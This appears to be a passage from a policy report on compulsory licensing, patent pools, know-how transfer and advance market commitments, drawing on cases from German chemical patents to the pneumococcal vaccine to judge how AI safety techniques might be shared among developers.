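The main weakness is that American firms chose which patents to license, and they may have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena therefore repeated the analysis using all the confiscated patents that firms could have licensed, whether or not they did, and the effect remained. But when they counted each patent only in its primary subclass, the increase fell to 8 percent, too small to rule out chance, although each additional licence still had a clear effect.

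The benefits also came slowly. The largest increase in patent applications began around 1929, six to nine years after most of the licences, because American chemists first had to learn what the patents left out. For example, BASF's patents on making ammonia described the temperatures and pressures in detail, but not the catalysts. A similar delay would make a licence on an AI technique worthless. But engineers at rival AI laboratories are much closer in skill than American and German chemists were in 1919, so they would probably learn faster.

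### How the German owners responded

Drug companies argue that compulsory licences discourage invention, because a company that expects only a small royalty has less reason to pay for research. Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention*, looked for this effect among the Germans whose American patents had been licensed. They collected 79,591 chemical patents that the German patent office had issued on applications from 1900 to 1930, and sorted them into 212 research fields. German inventors applied for the following numbers of patents per field each year:

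| Research fields | Until 1918 | After 1918 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 fields with American licences | 10.77 | 16.49 | +5.72 |
| 111 fields without | 5.05 | 5.54 | +0.49 |

Patenting therefore grew by 5.23 more patents a year in the fields with licences. Scientific breakthroughs or rising demand may have caused some of that growth, and would also have drawn foreign inventors into the same fields. After adjusting for foreigners' patents, Baten and colleagues put the increase at 2.97 patents a year, or 28 percent of the earlier average.

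A company that has lost patents may also file more just to obstruct its competitors. German patent owners had to pay a renewal fee that rose every year, so they had reason to drop patents of little value. Among patents kept for at least five years, the increase was 17 percent. The published version, *Compulsory licensing and innovation* (2017), reports a 30 percent increase among the firms whose patents the Americans had licensed, while the working paper's main estimate for them was 91 percent. The direction of the effect is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

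The most likely explanation is competition. Patenting grew most in fields where German companies had previously faced few competitors, which suggests that they responded to the American entrants by inventing more. But the study covers only one seizure in one foreign market, and the licences came as a surprise and applied to inventions that already existed. It therefore cannot show how companies would have behaved if they had expected their next inventions to be compulsorily licensed too.

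### The order that opened Bell's patents

In 1949 the US government sued to break up the Bell System, the country's telephone monopoly. The Defense Department lobbied on Bell's behalf, and the case ended in 1956 with a milder settlement. Bell had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free to almost anyone who asked, and to stay out of every business except telecommunications. It could still charge reasonable royalties on later patents.

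*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) matches Bell's patents with other companies' patents from the same year and field that had received as many citations before 1949. Patents have to cite the earlier patents they build on, so extra citations suggest that more inventions built on the cited patents. The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954. In the first five years that the settlement was in effect, other companies cited Bell's patents 17 percent more than they otherwise would have. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6 percent among large, old companies.

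None of this increase came in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) reported the same pattern in the published version. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so a competitor could use the patents for free but had almost nobody to sell to. A safety technique might likewise be of little use to an AI company without the computing power or data to apply it.

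The settlement is weaker evidence on whether licences discourage the owner. Bell built on its own patents less than before, though the decline was smaller than the gains elsewhere. But regulators set Bell's profits as a return on its investment, so losing royalties mattered less to it than it would to an ordinary company. Bell also did not compete in the industries where others used its patents most.

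Bell's transistor patents suggest that a licence doesn't have to be free for a technology to spread. In 1952, four years before the settlement, Bell began licensing them on standard terms to any company that paid $25,000 in advance, and offered training. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, found that patents building on the transistor then increased sharply, and that a later cut in royalties produced no further increase. For a technology that valuable, being able to get a licence seems to have mattered more than the exact price. So a state that licensed an AI technique could probably give the inventor a moderate royalty without putting off many users.

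### Nexavar in India

Bayer held an Indian patent on Nexavar, a drug that can prolong the lives of people with advanced liver or kidney cancer. Bayer charged about 280,000 rupees for a month's supply, roughly $5,600 at the time. Natco, an Indian maker of generic drugs, asked Bayer for a licence in December 2010. When Bayer did not agree, Natco applied to the Indian patent office for a compulsory licence and offered to sell the same quantity for 8,880 rupees, 97 percent less.

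Indian law allows anyone to apply for a compulsory licence three years after a patent is granted, on any of three grounds. In March 2012 the Controller of Patents found that Natco had proved all three: Bayer was supplying only about 2 percent of the patients who needed the drug, its price was not reasonably affordable, and it imported the drug instead of making it in India. Bayer replied that another Indian company, Cipla, was already selling a cheaper copy. The Controller disregarded this because Bayer was suing Cipla to stop those sales.

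The Controller set the royalty at 6 percent of Natco's sales and required the company to treat at least 600 poor patients a year for free. Bayer appealed, and in 2013 an appeal board upheld the licence but raised the royalty to 7 percent. The Bombay High Court ruled against Bayer in July 2014, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case that December. At 7 percent, Bayer earned about 620 rupees on each month's supply that Natco sold, so one pack sold at Bayer's own price brought it as much revenue as about 450 of Natco's. Bayer's loss was much smaller than this difference, because few of Natco's customers could have paid Bayer's price.

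Natco did not need Bayer's help to make the drug, and regulators had approved its version before it got the licence. Epstein and Kieff (2011) point out that a drug patent often covers a single, well-defined chemical. A competent chemist can make that chemical and check that it is the right one. An AI company trying to copy a rival's training method would have no similar way to check that it had succeeded.

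India's patent office did not grant another licence of this kind in the ten years after the Nexavar decision. It turned down applications for a leukaemia drug in 2013 and a diabetes drug in 2016.

Thailand had more trouble. In 2006 and 2007 its government authorised generic versions of two HIV drugs and a heart drug for public hospitals, with a royalty of 0.5 percent. Abbott, which made one of the HIV drugs, responded by withdrawing its applications to sell seven new medicines in the country. When Brazil licensed the HIV drug efavirenz in 2007, with a royalty of 1.5 percent, its maker Merck called the decision an "expropriation of intellectual property", as Moser and Voena note, but Brazil still imported generic copies from India. AI developers could respond as Abbott did. Several have already launched products later in the European Union than elsewhere, so if a government forced them to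 license a technique, its citizens might get new models late or not at all.

### The effect on future research

The most direct evidence on drug companies comes from a 2003 study. It compared their patenting and other research activity before and after six compulsory licences from the 1980s and 1990s, and found no uniform decline and very little sign of harm. But the comparison cannot show how much research the companies would have done without the licences, and six cases are too few to be conclusive.

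Together, the studies make it unlikely that every compulsory licence harms research, but they provide much less evidence about the effects of granting licences routinely. Suppose, using invented figures, that a drug costs $1 billion to develop and its maker expects $1.5 billion in profit before subtracting that cost, with 1 percent of the profit coming from India. Losing the Indian profit would cost the company $15 million, and it would still develop the drug. If the United States and Europe supplied 80 percent of the profit and licences there eliminated it, only $300 million would be left, less than the development cost, and the company would not start. Nexavar resembles the first case because India was a small part of its market. Bayer's chief executive said in 2013 that the company had developed the drug for Western patients who could afford it.

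A licence imposed by the United States or the European Union would apply in an AI developer's most important markets, so the industry's objection is stronger for AI than it was for Nexavar. But AI developers do not rely on licence fees to pay for safety research. They do it partly to make their own models more reliable and to avoid disasters, and they would still have those reasons if they had to share the results. They might well continue the research but write less of it down, or avoid patents altogether, so that the state had nothing to license.

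### What a state can compel from an AI developer

A compulsory licence gives permission to use what a patent already discloses. It would not help competitors use an unpublished training method, because they would not know how the method works. The state would first have to find out that the method existed, make the developer explain it, and have legal authority to pass the explanation to competitors. Article 31 of TRIPS covers only patents, and Article 39 requires states to protect trade secrets.

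The EU's AI Act already requires companies that offer general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, on request. The documentation must cover training methods and the reasons for the main design choices. For the most capable models, it must also describe in detail how the developer tested the model against attacks, aligned it and fine-tuned it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also run its own tests on a model and demand access to it, including its source code.

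A regulator in Brussels might therefore learn about a developer's unpublished safety technique, but it could not give the technique to a rival. Article 78 of the Act requires officials and any outside experts they appoint to protect trade secrets, and nothing in the Act lets the Commission license what it learns. The documents might not help a rival much anyway, since they could satisfy the regulator and still leave out most of the know-how.

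American law requires less of AI developers. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, that required developers of very large models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act lets the government demand information from companies, but restricts the release of anything they submit in confidence. The Federal Trade Commission can also order companies to answer questions about their business, but it cannot legally publish their trade secrets. Any federal official who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but allows them to redact trade secrets.

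Competition law is the main exception. In 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position and ordered it to give rival makers of server software the unpublished information they needed to work with Windows. Microsoft at first asked for 2.98 percent of a rival's product revenue for the secret information. It settled on a flat fee of €10,000 only in October 2007, after losing in court, and the Commission later fined it €899 million for the prices it had charged in the meantime. In the United States, a federal judge ordered Google in September 2025 to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, and Google appealed. In both cases the authorities first had to prove that the company had broken competition law. Keeping a safety technique secret would not by itself break that law. The delay would also be a problem, because if a technique lost half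 its value every year, less than a tenth would remain after the three and a half years it took to settle Microsoft's price.

Pesticide law offers a faster model. A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must submit safety data, which can be expensive to produce. Since 1978, a later applicant has been able to rely on a competitor's data if it offers to pay and any period of exclusive use has ended. That period is usually ten years for a new active ingredient. If the two companies cannot agree on a price, an arbitrator sets it. The regulator consults the data, so the later applicant doesn't need to see it. A similar law for AI, with a much shorter period of exclusive use, could let one developer rely on another's tests of a monitoring tool they both use. The developer relying on those tests would not learn how to train a safer model.

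The pesticide scheme also led to the most relevant ruling on what the government would owe. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so the government may have to pay if it takes them. The government would owe nothing for data a company had submitted knowing others might use it, but might have to pay for data the government had promised to keep confidential.

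If Congress ordered an AI developer to share a secret method with its rivals, the government would probably have to compensate the developer for its loss, so the order would in effect be a buyout with an unwilling seller. A court would have to work out the sum, and the developer would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the loss. The developer would also write the explanation of the method, and could leave out details, as BASF did about its catalysts.

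## Licence pools for medicines, COVID-19 vaccines and AI models

Companies join licence pools by choice, so pools avoid most of the disputes that compulsory licences cause. The best-documented one is the Medicines Patent Pool, a non-profit that the global health agency Unitaid set up in 2010. It asks drug companies for permission to use their patents and passes that permission on to makers of generic drugs, who sell cheap copies in developing countries. According to its *Licensing for Public Health*, the pool licenses each patent to several manufacturers, sometimes in exchange for royalties.

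One of the Medicines Patent Pool's most important licences covers dolutegravir, an HIV drug that belongs to ViiV, a company founded by GSK and Pfizer. ViiV signed one agreement for adults and another for children in April 2014. According to the Pool's *Dolutegravir Adult (DTG)*, the adult licence lets any qualified company make the drug anywhere in the world. The company can sell it only in the listed countries, of which there are at least 95, or where no patent prevents the sale. Manufacturers pay no royalty in 82 of the listed countries. In the other 13, which include India and the Philippines, they pay ViiV a royalty and can sell only to the public sector.

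Medical Brief reports royalties of 5 to 10 percent of the local price. These royalties helped to widen the licence. The Medicines Patent Pool's *Fourth Amended and Restated Sublicence Agreement* (2025) records that the two sides wanted to see whether tiered royalties could bring in more middle-income countries. The children's version carries no royalty and, according to the Medicines Patent Pool's *Dolutegravir Paediatrics (DTG)*, covers 123 countries. Intellectual Property Watch (2017) reported that ViiV also waived data exclusivity, which can stop a generic company from relying on the original maker's trial results, and allowed manufacturers to combine dolutegravir with other HIV drugs.

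ViiV earns very little from each patient. The standard daily tablet, which combines dolutegravir with two older drugs, costs about $37 per person per year, according to the Medicines Patent Pool's *Breaking new ground*. Even if a 5 percent royalty applied to the whole tablet, ViiV would receive $1.85 a year. In the United States, the list price of dolutegravir alone is more than $20,000 a year, so one American patient at that price is worth more to ViiV than 10,000 patients in a country where the royalty applies. But ViiV gives up very little, because few people in the listed countries could have paid a high price, and the licence keeps cheap copies out of its main markets.

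This division of the market makes the pool possible. CERDI (2026), a French research centre, describes an economic model of the pool that assumes companies will join only if they earn at least as much as they would by licensing alone. A drug company can meet that condition by licensing its patents only for countries where it expected to earn little. According to Managing IP's *Medicines Patent Pool model increases access to medicine with solid business case*, poor countries that failed to get a deal could also resort to compulsory licences, so some patent owners had less to gain by staying out.

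AI developers have no comparable group of poor customers they could leave to rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell to many of the same companies in the same countries, and a training method that helps a rival in one country helps it everywhere. A developer could instead license a method for limited uses, such as academic research or models below a certain size. The developer would give up little, but the licence would exclude the competitors whose models pose the greatest danger.

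### Effects on supply and research

By the end of 2025 the Medicines Patent Pool had agreements with 22 patent owners covering 44 products, and its licensees had supplied 62.14 billion doses. The pool's *From Innovation to Access* estimates that the licences saved $2.6 billion and provided 6.7 million additional patient-years of treatment. The dose count includes sales that would have happened anyway, and the other two figures depend on the pool's own estimate of what would have happened without the licences.

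Two independent studies test that more carefully. In *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries* (2021), Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman compared licensing and sales of HIV, hepatitis C and tuberculosis drugs in low- and middle-income countries before and after a patent entered the pool. They tried several ways to account for patents and countries not entering the pool at random. Licensing to generic companies rose sharply and immediately, but sales rose much less. The economists traced the gap to the pool's practice of bundling many countries into one licence. A manufacturer that wants to sell in Kenya also gets a licence covering dozens of small countries, and never ships anything to some of them.

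Lucy Xiaolu Wang reached a more positive conclusion about supply in *Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool* (2022). She applied the difference-in-differences method used in the studies of German chemical patents to data on licensing contracts, public drug purchases, clinical trials and drug approvals. She found that the pool substantially increased the supply of generic drugs. Drug companies and public institutions also ran more clinical trials on the drugs involved, and approvals of new products followed. Wang estimated that the benefits far exceeded the cost of running the pool.

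The increase in research is encouraging, but much of it probably went into new combinations and formulations of known drugs, which a pool makes easier to develop. For example, some of the pool's licensees sell a tablet that combines dolutegravir with a drug from another company, Gilead. Kremer worried that a government buying such complementary patents one at a time would pay for them almost twice over. A pool avoids this because manufacturers get both licences in one place and pay only on what they sell.

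A patent pool among direct competitors can discourage innovation. *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* (Lampe and Moser, 2010) found that members of the pool that the leading American sewing machine companies formed in 1856 patented less while it lasted, and that patenting recovered only after it ended in 1877. Members could license the pooled patents more cheaply than outsiders, who also faced a greater risk of being sued. An AI pool would be more like this one than like the Medicines Patent Pool, whose licensees mostly sell where the patent owners don't.

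### COVID-19 and what patents leave out

HIV pills are also much easier to copy than vaccines. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine consists of mRNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions, inside tiny particles of fat. The maker has to produce very pure mRNA, mix it with the fats at the right speed and keep the particles the same size from one batch to the next. Patents describe much of this in general terms, but a new manufacturer can't learn from them how to do it reliably.

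In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents against other vaccine makers while the pandemic lasted. It did not offer to teach anyone its process. In March 2022 it narrowed the promise to vaccines for 92 low- and middle-income countries, and that August it sued Pfizer and BioNTech over their rival vaccine. The promise covered only Moderna's own patents. Arbutus and Genevant were by then suing Moderna over the fat particles that carry the vaccine's mRNA, and a company that copied the vaccine might have faced the same claim. No company appears to have relied on the promise to bring a copy to market.

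In May 2020 the WHO and Costa Rica launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP), which asked companies to share data and know-how as well as patents. Pfizer's chief executive called the idea nonsense. The pool did not receive its first licence until November 2021, when Spain's national research council contributed an antibody test. In May 2022 the US National Institutes of Health licensed several treatments, early-stage vaccines and diagnostic tools to the pool, according to an announcement reprinted by Infojustice. The Taiwanese company Medigen contributed its vaccine in 2023, but Pfizer, BioNTech, Moderna and AstraZeneca never joined.

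Drug companies were much more willing to license COVID-19 pills. Merck, Pfizer and Shionogi licensed antivirals through the Medicines Patent Pool, and between them the three licences covered 119 countries with 56 percent of the world's people. The companies charged no royalty during the emergency and 5 percent on public-sector sales afterwards. They could keep the rich countries for themselves, whereas C-TAP wanted worldwide licences. They could also use know-how to control sales that their patents didn't block. A generic company could sell outside the listed countries if it infringed no patent there, but not if it had used the optional know-how that came with the licence.

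Public funders could have demanded more at the start. The US government paid Moderna about $2.5 billion to develop the vaccine and supply the first 100 million doses, but did not require it to teach other manufacturers how to make it. DNDi's *Implementing Article 9.5 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) describes a treaty provision, prompted by such failures, that obliges member states to develop policies on access conditions for the pandemic research they fund. A foundation that pays for AI safety research could similarly make the release of code and training details a condition of the grant, since it has far more bargaining power before the work begins than after it succeeds. Such a condition would not cover methods that laboratories develop with their own money.

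### The vaccine hub in South Africa

In June 2021 the WHO announced that a group in South Africa would learn to make mRNA vaccines and then teach manufacturers in other developing countries. Moderna and Pfizer declined to help. Afrigen, a small biotechnology company in Cape Town, decided to copy Moderna's vaccine anyway, partly because of the patent promise and partly because a lot of information was public. Researchers at Stanford had published the vaccine's genetic sequence after reading it from leftover doses.

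Afrigen had a small laboratory batch by early February 2022, less than eight months after the announcement. Copying the vaccine in a laboratory was therefore easier than the work that remained, which was to make it consistently in larger amounts and prove that it was safe and effective. The WHO expected clinical trials to begin in late 2022 and approval to follow in 2024. The trials did not start on time, but even on the original schedule, approval would have come after the emergency, which the WHO declared over in May 2023.

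A transfer can be fast when the inventor cooperates. Moderna signed an agreement with its Swiss contractor Lonza in May 2020, and the companies planned to begin the transfer in June and make the first American batches in July. Lonza's Swiss plant was supplying the vaccine's active ingredient by early 2021, about nine months after the agreement. The South African schedule, by contrast, allowed at least two and a half years from announcement to approval.

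Missing know-how explains only part of that difference. Lonza was a large, experienced manufacturer, while Afrigen had to build up much of its capacity as it went. Afrigen's vaccine also needed its own trials, whereas Moderna had already run trials of the product Lonza was making. WHO officials thought that help from one of the original makers could have saved a year or more. A reasonable estimate is therefore that refusing to share know-how and trial data caused a delay of one to two years. An AI safety technique could lose most of its value in that time.

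The next step was slow, even though manufacturers had someone willing to teach them. By the end of 2025, 13 manufacturers had received training through the programme, but only three had completed the transfer and produced their first batches: Biovac in South Africa, Sinergium in Argentina and Biological E in India. Falling demand for COVID-19 vaccines had made the work much less urgent by then, but these were established companies that wanted the technology and had permission to use it.

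The Medicines Patent Pool has since made know-how a larger part of its work. KnowledgeGov's *MPP–Roche Voluntary Licence* (2026) lists transferring technology and know-how among the pool's functions, along with patent licences. The Medicines Patent Pool's *MPP, SwiftPharma and CSIR sign technology transfer agreement to advance STI prevention* (2026) describes an agreement the pool signed in October 2026 with SwiftPharma, a Belgian biotechnology company, to transfer a plant-based manufacturing method to a South African research council.

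### The Shared AI License Foundation

AI companies now have a licence pool, but it covers only patents. On 8 April 2026, Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft launched the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL) and became its board members. eBay and TD Bank Group joined as board observers, and Block and Figma as ordinary members. SAIL's stated purpose is to speed up the development of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products, by keeping money from being spent on patent disputes (Shared AI License Foundation, 2026).

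Each SAIL member lets all the others use its patents in this field. The licence is worldwide, royalty-free and non-exclusive, and members cannot transfer it or pass it on, according to CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026). Membership costs $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies. Even if all nine participants paid in full, SAIL would collect only $225,000 a year, which might cover administration but could not pay anyone for an invention.

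*Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (Scherer, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the licence covers. Members can use each other's patents for foundation models and the software that supports them, including training software. The licence excludes hardware, user applications, user interfaces and versions of a model built for a particular field. Genentech, for instance, would not have to license a patent on using a model to design drugs.

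SAIL's members have filed or acquired more than 33,000 families of related patents since 2019, but most of these probably fall outside the licence. Scherer cites an analysis that found only 4.3 percent of IBM's portfolio, 3 percent of Microsoft's and 1.7 percent of Meta's would qualify as "covered technologies" under section 6.5 of the membership agreement. If similar rates apply to the 33,000, the members are sharing fewer than 1,500 patent families. IBM owns about 60 percent of the qualifying patents and Microsoft 32 percent. Anthropic owns 0.3 percent, although 41 percent of its small portfolio would qualify.

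OpenAI, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Nvidia and xAI had not joined SAIL when Scherer wrote in April. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought that some leading companies preferred to keep their tools proprietary because they were doing well. SAIL's manager, Linda Biel, had not ruled out Chinese members but did not want to admit companies with a history of disregarding intellectual property. *Microsoft’s Choi says AI needs new IP playbook* (Scherer, 2026) reports that SAIL was still looking for members at the end of May. No new members appear to have joined since. SAIL is modelled on the Open Invention Network, which protects open-source software in a similar way and has thousands of members. *The World’s Largest Patent Cross-License Evolves* (Open Invention Network, 2026) reports that the network is free for small businesses and has charged larger companies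 according to their revenue since January 2026.

SAIL's licence has no separate category for safety techniques. It covers model training, so a patent on a method of alignment training would probably qualify, as would a patent on training a model faster. A patent on a testing tool might qualify as supporting software, but a monitor built into a customer's application would probably fall under the exclusion for user applications. Nothing in SAIL's announcement or in the accounts of its terms suggests that members must disclose unpublished methods. A company could therefore license every relevant patent it owns and still keep its best safety technique secret.

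SAIL may still remove a small obstacle, though patents were never the main barrier to sharing safety techniques. If Microsoft independently develops a monitoring method that IBM has patented, Microsoft can use it without fear of a lawsuit.

OpenAI has made a promise similar to Moderna's. Its *Our approach to patents* (2025) pledges to use the company's patents only defensively, unless someone brings or supports a patent claim against OpenAI or harms it or its users. The law firm MBHB's *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) criticised the breadth of these exceptions. In Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge*, Ghosh, a law professor, doubted that the pledge had legal force and noted that OpenAI could still enforce its copyrights, contracts and trade secrets. Trade secrecy is usually the most important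 of these protections for a training method.

### What a laboratory would have to hand over

Some of the companies missing from SAIL do share working code. OpenAI and Google are members of the Agentic AI Foundation, as are Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Campus Technology's *Newly Launched Agentic AI Foundation Brings Together Tech Giants* (2025). The foundation's projects include the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. Each company gains when others adopt the same standard, much as Anthropic gained from giving away Petri, but a company that shares a training method gets no such benefit.

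Sharing a whole method is fairly simple legally. OpenMDW, a Linux Foundation licence, covers a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), documentation, training data and output, according to *NVIDIA Lends Support to OpenMDW Licensing Framework for AI Models*. Mondaq's *AI Drives Need for New Open Source Licenses* says it also grants trade secret rights. But like any licence, it applies only to what the owner chooses to release.

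Suppose a laboratory has a method that trains models to report when they have failed at a task. A rival with permission to use the method would also need the code, including the scripts that prepare the data and score the answers. It would need the training examples, or at least the instructions and models that produced them, because a small change in the examples might train the model to report failures that never happened. It would also need the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as how fast the model learns and how many examples it sees. Settings that work for one model may not work for another, so the laboratory should explain how it chose them.

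Knowing which attempts failed would save the rival the most time, but a published paper is most likely to leave these out. The laboratory might have found, for example, that the method worked only after ordinary alignment training, or that it made the model admit mistakes so readily that it stopped attempting hard tasks. The rival could find this out for itself, but each attempt would take computing power and days or weeks of work. The laboratory's engineers would remember many failures they never wrote down, so someone would also have to pay for their time.

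The time of a laboratory's best safety engineers may be the hardest part to buy, because they are scarce and can't improve their own company's models while they are helping a rival. They would also need to see enough of the rival's training process to work out why the method was failing there, which neither company would welcome. Competition law restricts what they could discuss. An independent laboratory that had already reproduced the method for the funder could help each developer separately instead, much as the South African hub was meant to teach other manufacturers. Unlike the hub, it would have the inventor's help from the start.

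A funder should therefore pay for a working result rather than for permission or a document. It could hold back part of the money until a second developer had trained a model with the method and an outside tester had confirmed the improvement. The inventor would then have a reason to mention the failed attempts and answer questions. But the second developer would also have to cooperate, and it might have little interest in using its computing power to help a competitor get paid. The funder would probably have to cover the second developer's costs as well.

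## The advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines

An advance market commitment also pays only for a working product. Kremer, who designed the patent auction, proposed the idea in 2000 for diseases such as malaria, which mainly affect people too poor to attract drug companies. In return for a subsidy from donors, a company agrees to keep its vaccine's price low afterwards.

Buyers' bargaining power, as well as poverty, discourages companies from investing in vaccines. A vaccine company has to pay for research and a factory before it can sell anything, and cannot get that money back if the sale goes badly. Once the factory exists, a government or aid agency that buys most of the doses can push the price down towards the cost of making them. Economists call this hold-up, and a company that expects it will build a small factory or none.

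In a hypothetical example, suppose a factory costs $300 million and can make 100 million doses for another $1 each, and the buyer values each dose at $6. The doses are worth $500 million more than they cost to make, which is more than the factory's cost, so the factory is worth building. But if the company and the buyer negotiate the price after the factory is built and split the $500 million equally, the company receives $250 million and loses $50 million overall. If the buyer had committed in advance to paying $4.50 a dose, the company would have made a $50 million profit and the buyer would still have gained $150 million.

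In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) built the first formal model of such commitments and found that the best design depends on how far along the product is. If nobody has invented the vaccine, the reward has to make research worth starting. If the vaccine is nearly ready, the main problem is getting companies to build enough capacity. A simple subsidy per dose does little for capacity, because a company without competitors can build a small factory and collect the whole fund slowly. Sponsors therefore do better by tying the money to how much a company promises to supply.

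### How the commitment worked

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the World Health Organization put its toll in developing countries at more than 700,000 children under five each year. A children's vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, but it left out several strains common in Africa and Asia. Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to get better vaccines to poor countries. They ran the programme through Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in those countries, with UNICEF as the purchasing agent. It worked like this:

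1. Technical experts wrote a "target product profile", which set out the strains a vaccine had to cover and other minimum requirements.
2. The designers estimated that the 73 eligible countries would eventually need 200 million doses a year, and UNICEF invited companies to offer part of that amount.
3. A company that won a contract promised a fixed number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. Its share of the 200 million doses determined its share of the $1.5 billion.
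4. The WHO checked the vaccine's quality, and an independent committee decided whether it met the profile. If it failed, the donors paid nothing.
5. On roughly the first fifth of its doses, the company received a subsidy of $3.50 on top of the price. After that it received only the price, known as the tail price.

The $1.5 billion covered only the subsidies. Gavi paid most of the ordinary price from its general budget, and countries typically contributed $0.20 a dose. In 2019, Gavi spent $448 million on the vaccine and related costs, and $74 million of that came from the $1.5 billion.

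The commitment was also weaker than its name suggests, because hardly anyone was required to buy the vaccine. The donors were legally required to pay the subsidies, and the World Bank guaranteed their pledges. But according to Dalberg's *The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2013), an evaluation that Gavi commissioned, UNICEF guaranteed purchases worth only 6 percent of each contract. GSK and Pfizer, the two companies that won the first contracts, said this was too little to affect their decisions.

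### What GSK earned from its first contract

In March 2010 GSK promised 30 million doses a year for ten years. That was 15 percent of the expected need, so GSK received 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. At $3.50 a dose, this covered about 64 million of its 300 million doses. Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* for 2019 shows that GSK cut its tail price to $3.05 from 2017. It also shows that 286 million of the 600 million doses in GSK's and Pfizer's first contracts fell in the years up to 2016. If half of those came from GSK, its revenue was as follows:

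| Payment | Doses | Per dose | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy from the fund | 64 million | $3.50 | $225 million |
| Tail price, up to 2016 | 143 million | $3.50 | $501 million |
| Tail price, from 2017 | 157 million | $3.05 | $479 million |
| Whole contract | 300 million | about $4.00 | about $1.2 billion |

The subsidy was less than a fifth of GSK's revenue, but GSK received it early. On the same assumption, GSK had delivered all its subsidised doses by the end of 2013, with more than three-quarters of the contract still to supply.

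Nobody outside the companies knew how much of this would be profit. Consultants advising the designers estimated production costs at anywhere from below $1 to above $3.25 a dose, and their estimates varied widely even for the same manufacturer. The contract would have brought GSK about $900 million more than its costs if a dose cost $1 to produce, and about $230 million more if it cost $3.25. The companies had initially suggested prices of $10 to $20.

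### What the commitment achieved

Purchases of the vaccine rose from 7 million doses in 2010 to 161 million in 2019, and 60 countries had introduced it by then. Gavi expected that more than 225 million children would have been immunised by the end of that year. Coverage across the 73 countries was only 48 percent in 2018, partly because India had started in 2017 and in just five states.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, credit the vaccine with saving an estimated 700,000 lives at a cost of $83 per year of healthy life saved, which makes it excellent value. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), a second evaluation for Gavi, estimated that the vaccine had prevented 230,000 to 290,000 deaths by 2015 and would prevent a little over three million by 2030. The founders' target was seven million, and the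 projection fell short mainly because researchers had lowered their estimates of how many children the disease kills.

These figures measure the effect of the vaccine, but Gavi would probably have bought some doses without the commitment. To estimate what the commitment added, Kremer and his co-authors compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi paid for both over a similar period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an advance market commitment. For each year after a vaccine's launch, they divided coverage in Gavi's countries by coverage in the whole world. By this measure, Gavi's countries caught up with the world almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. If pneumococcal coverage had grown as slowly as rotavirus coverage, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine,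 and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

That comparison probably overstates the commitment's effect. Pneumococcus kills more children than rotavirus does, so countries had more reason to introduce its vaccine quickly. Boston Consulting Group found a similar gap: 53 countries introduced the pneumococcal vaccine in its first six years, while only 19 introduced the rotavirus vaccine in the equivalent period. But it also pointed to earlier awareness campaigns, a strong WHO recommendation and more than $1.18 billion of ordinary Gavi money. *Unjournal Evals*, an outside review of the 2020 paper, called for robustness checks on its estimates. The three people who wrote the paper had helped to design the commitment, and they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it.

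However, even a small effect could have justified the expense. If the $1.5 billion fund gained 12 million years of healthy life, it cost $125 per year of healthy life. If the commitment caused only a tenth of the difference from rotavirus, the cost was $1,250, excluding the ordinary price of the extra doses. The WHO's rule of thumb would still treat that as highly cost-effective, because it is below $1,638, the average income per person in Gavi's countries in 2009.

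The evidence that companies built more capacity is fairly good. According to Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), the French version of the final evaluation, GSK and Pfizer together invested about $500 million, though they had planned at least part of this beforehand. This investment did not prevent shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014. UNICEF was partly responsible, because it held back part of each contract round hoping to attract a third supplier. That supplier, the Serum Institute of India, entered the market in 2020, five years later than expected.

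### The case against it

*Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020), by the medical charity Doctors Without Borders (MSF), argues that the donors chose the wrong disease. MSF points out that companies had already developed a pneumococcal vaccine, and that poor countries went without it because of its price.

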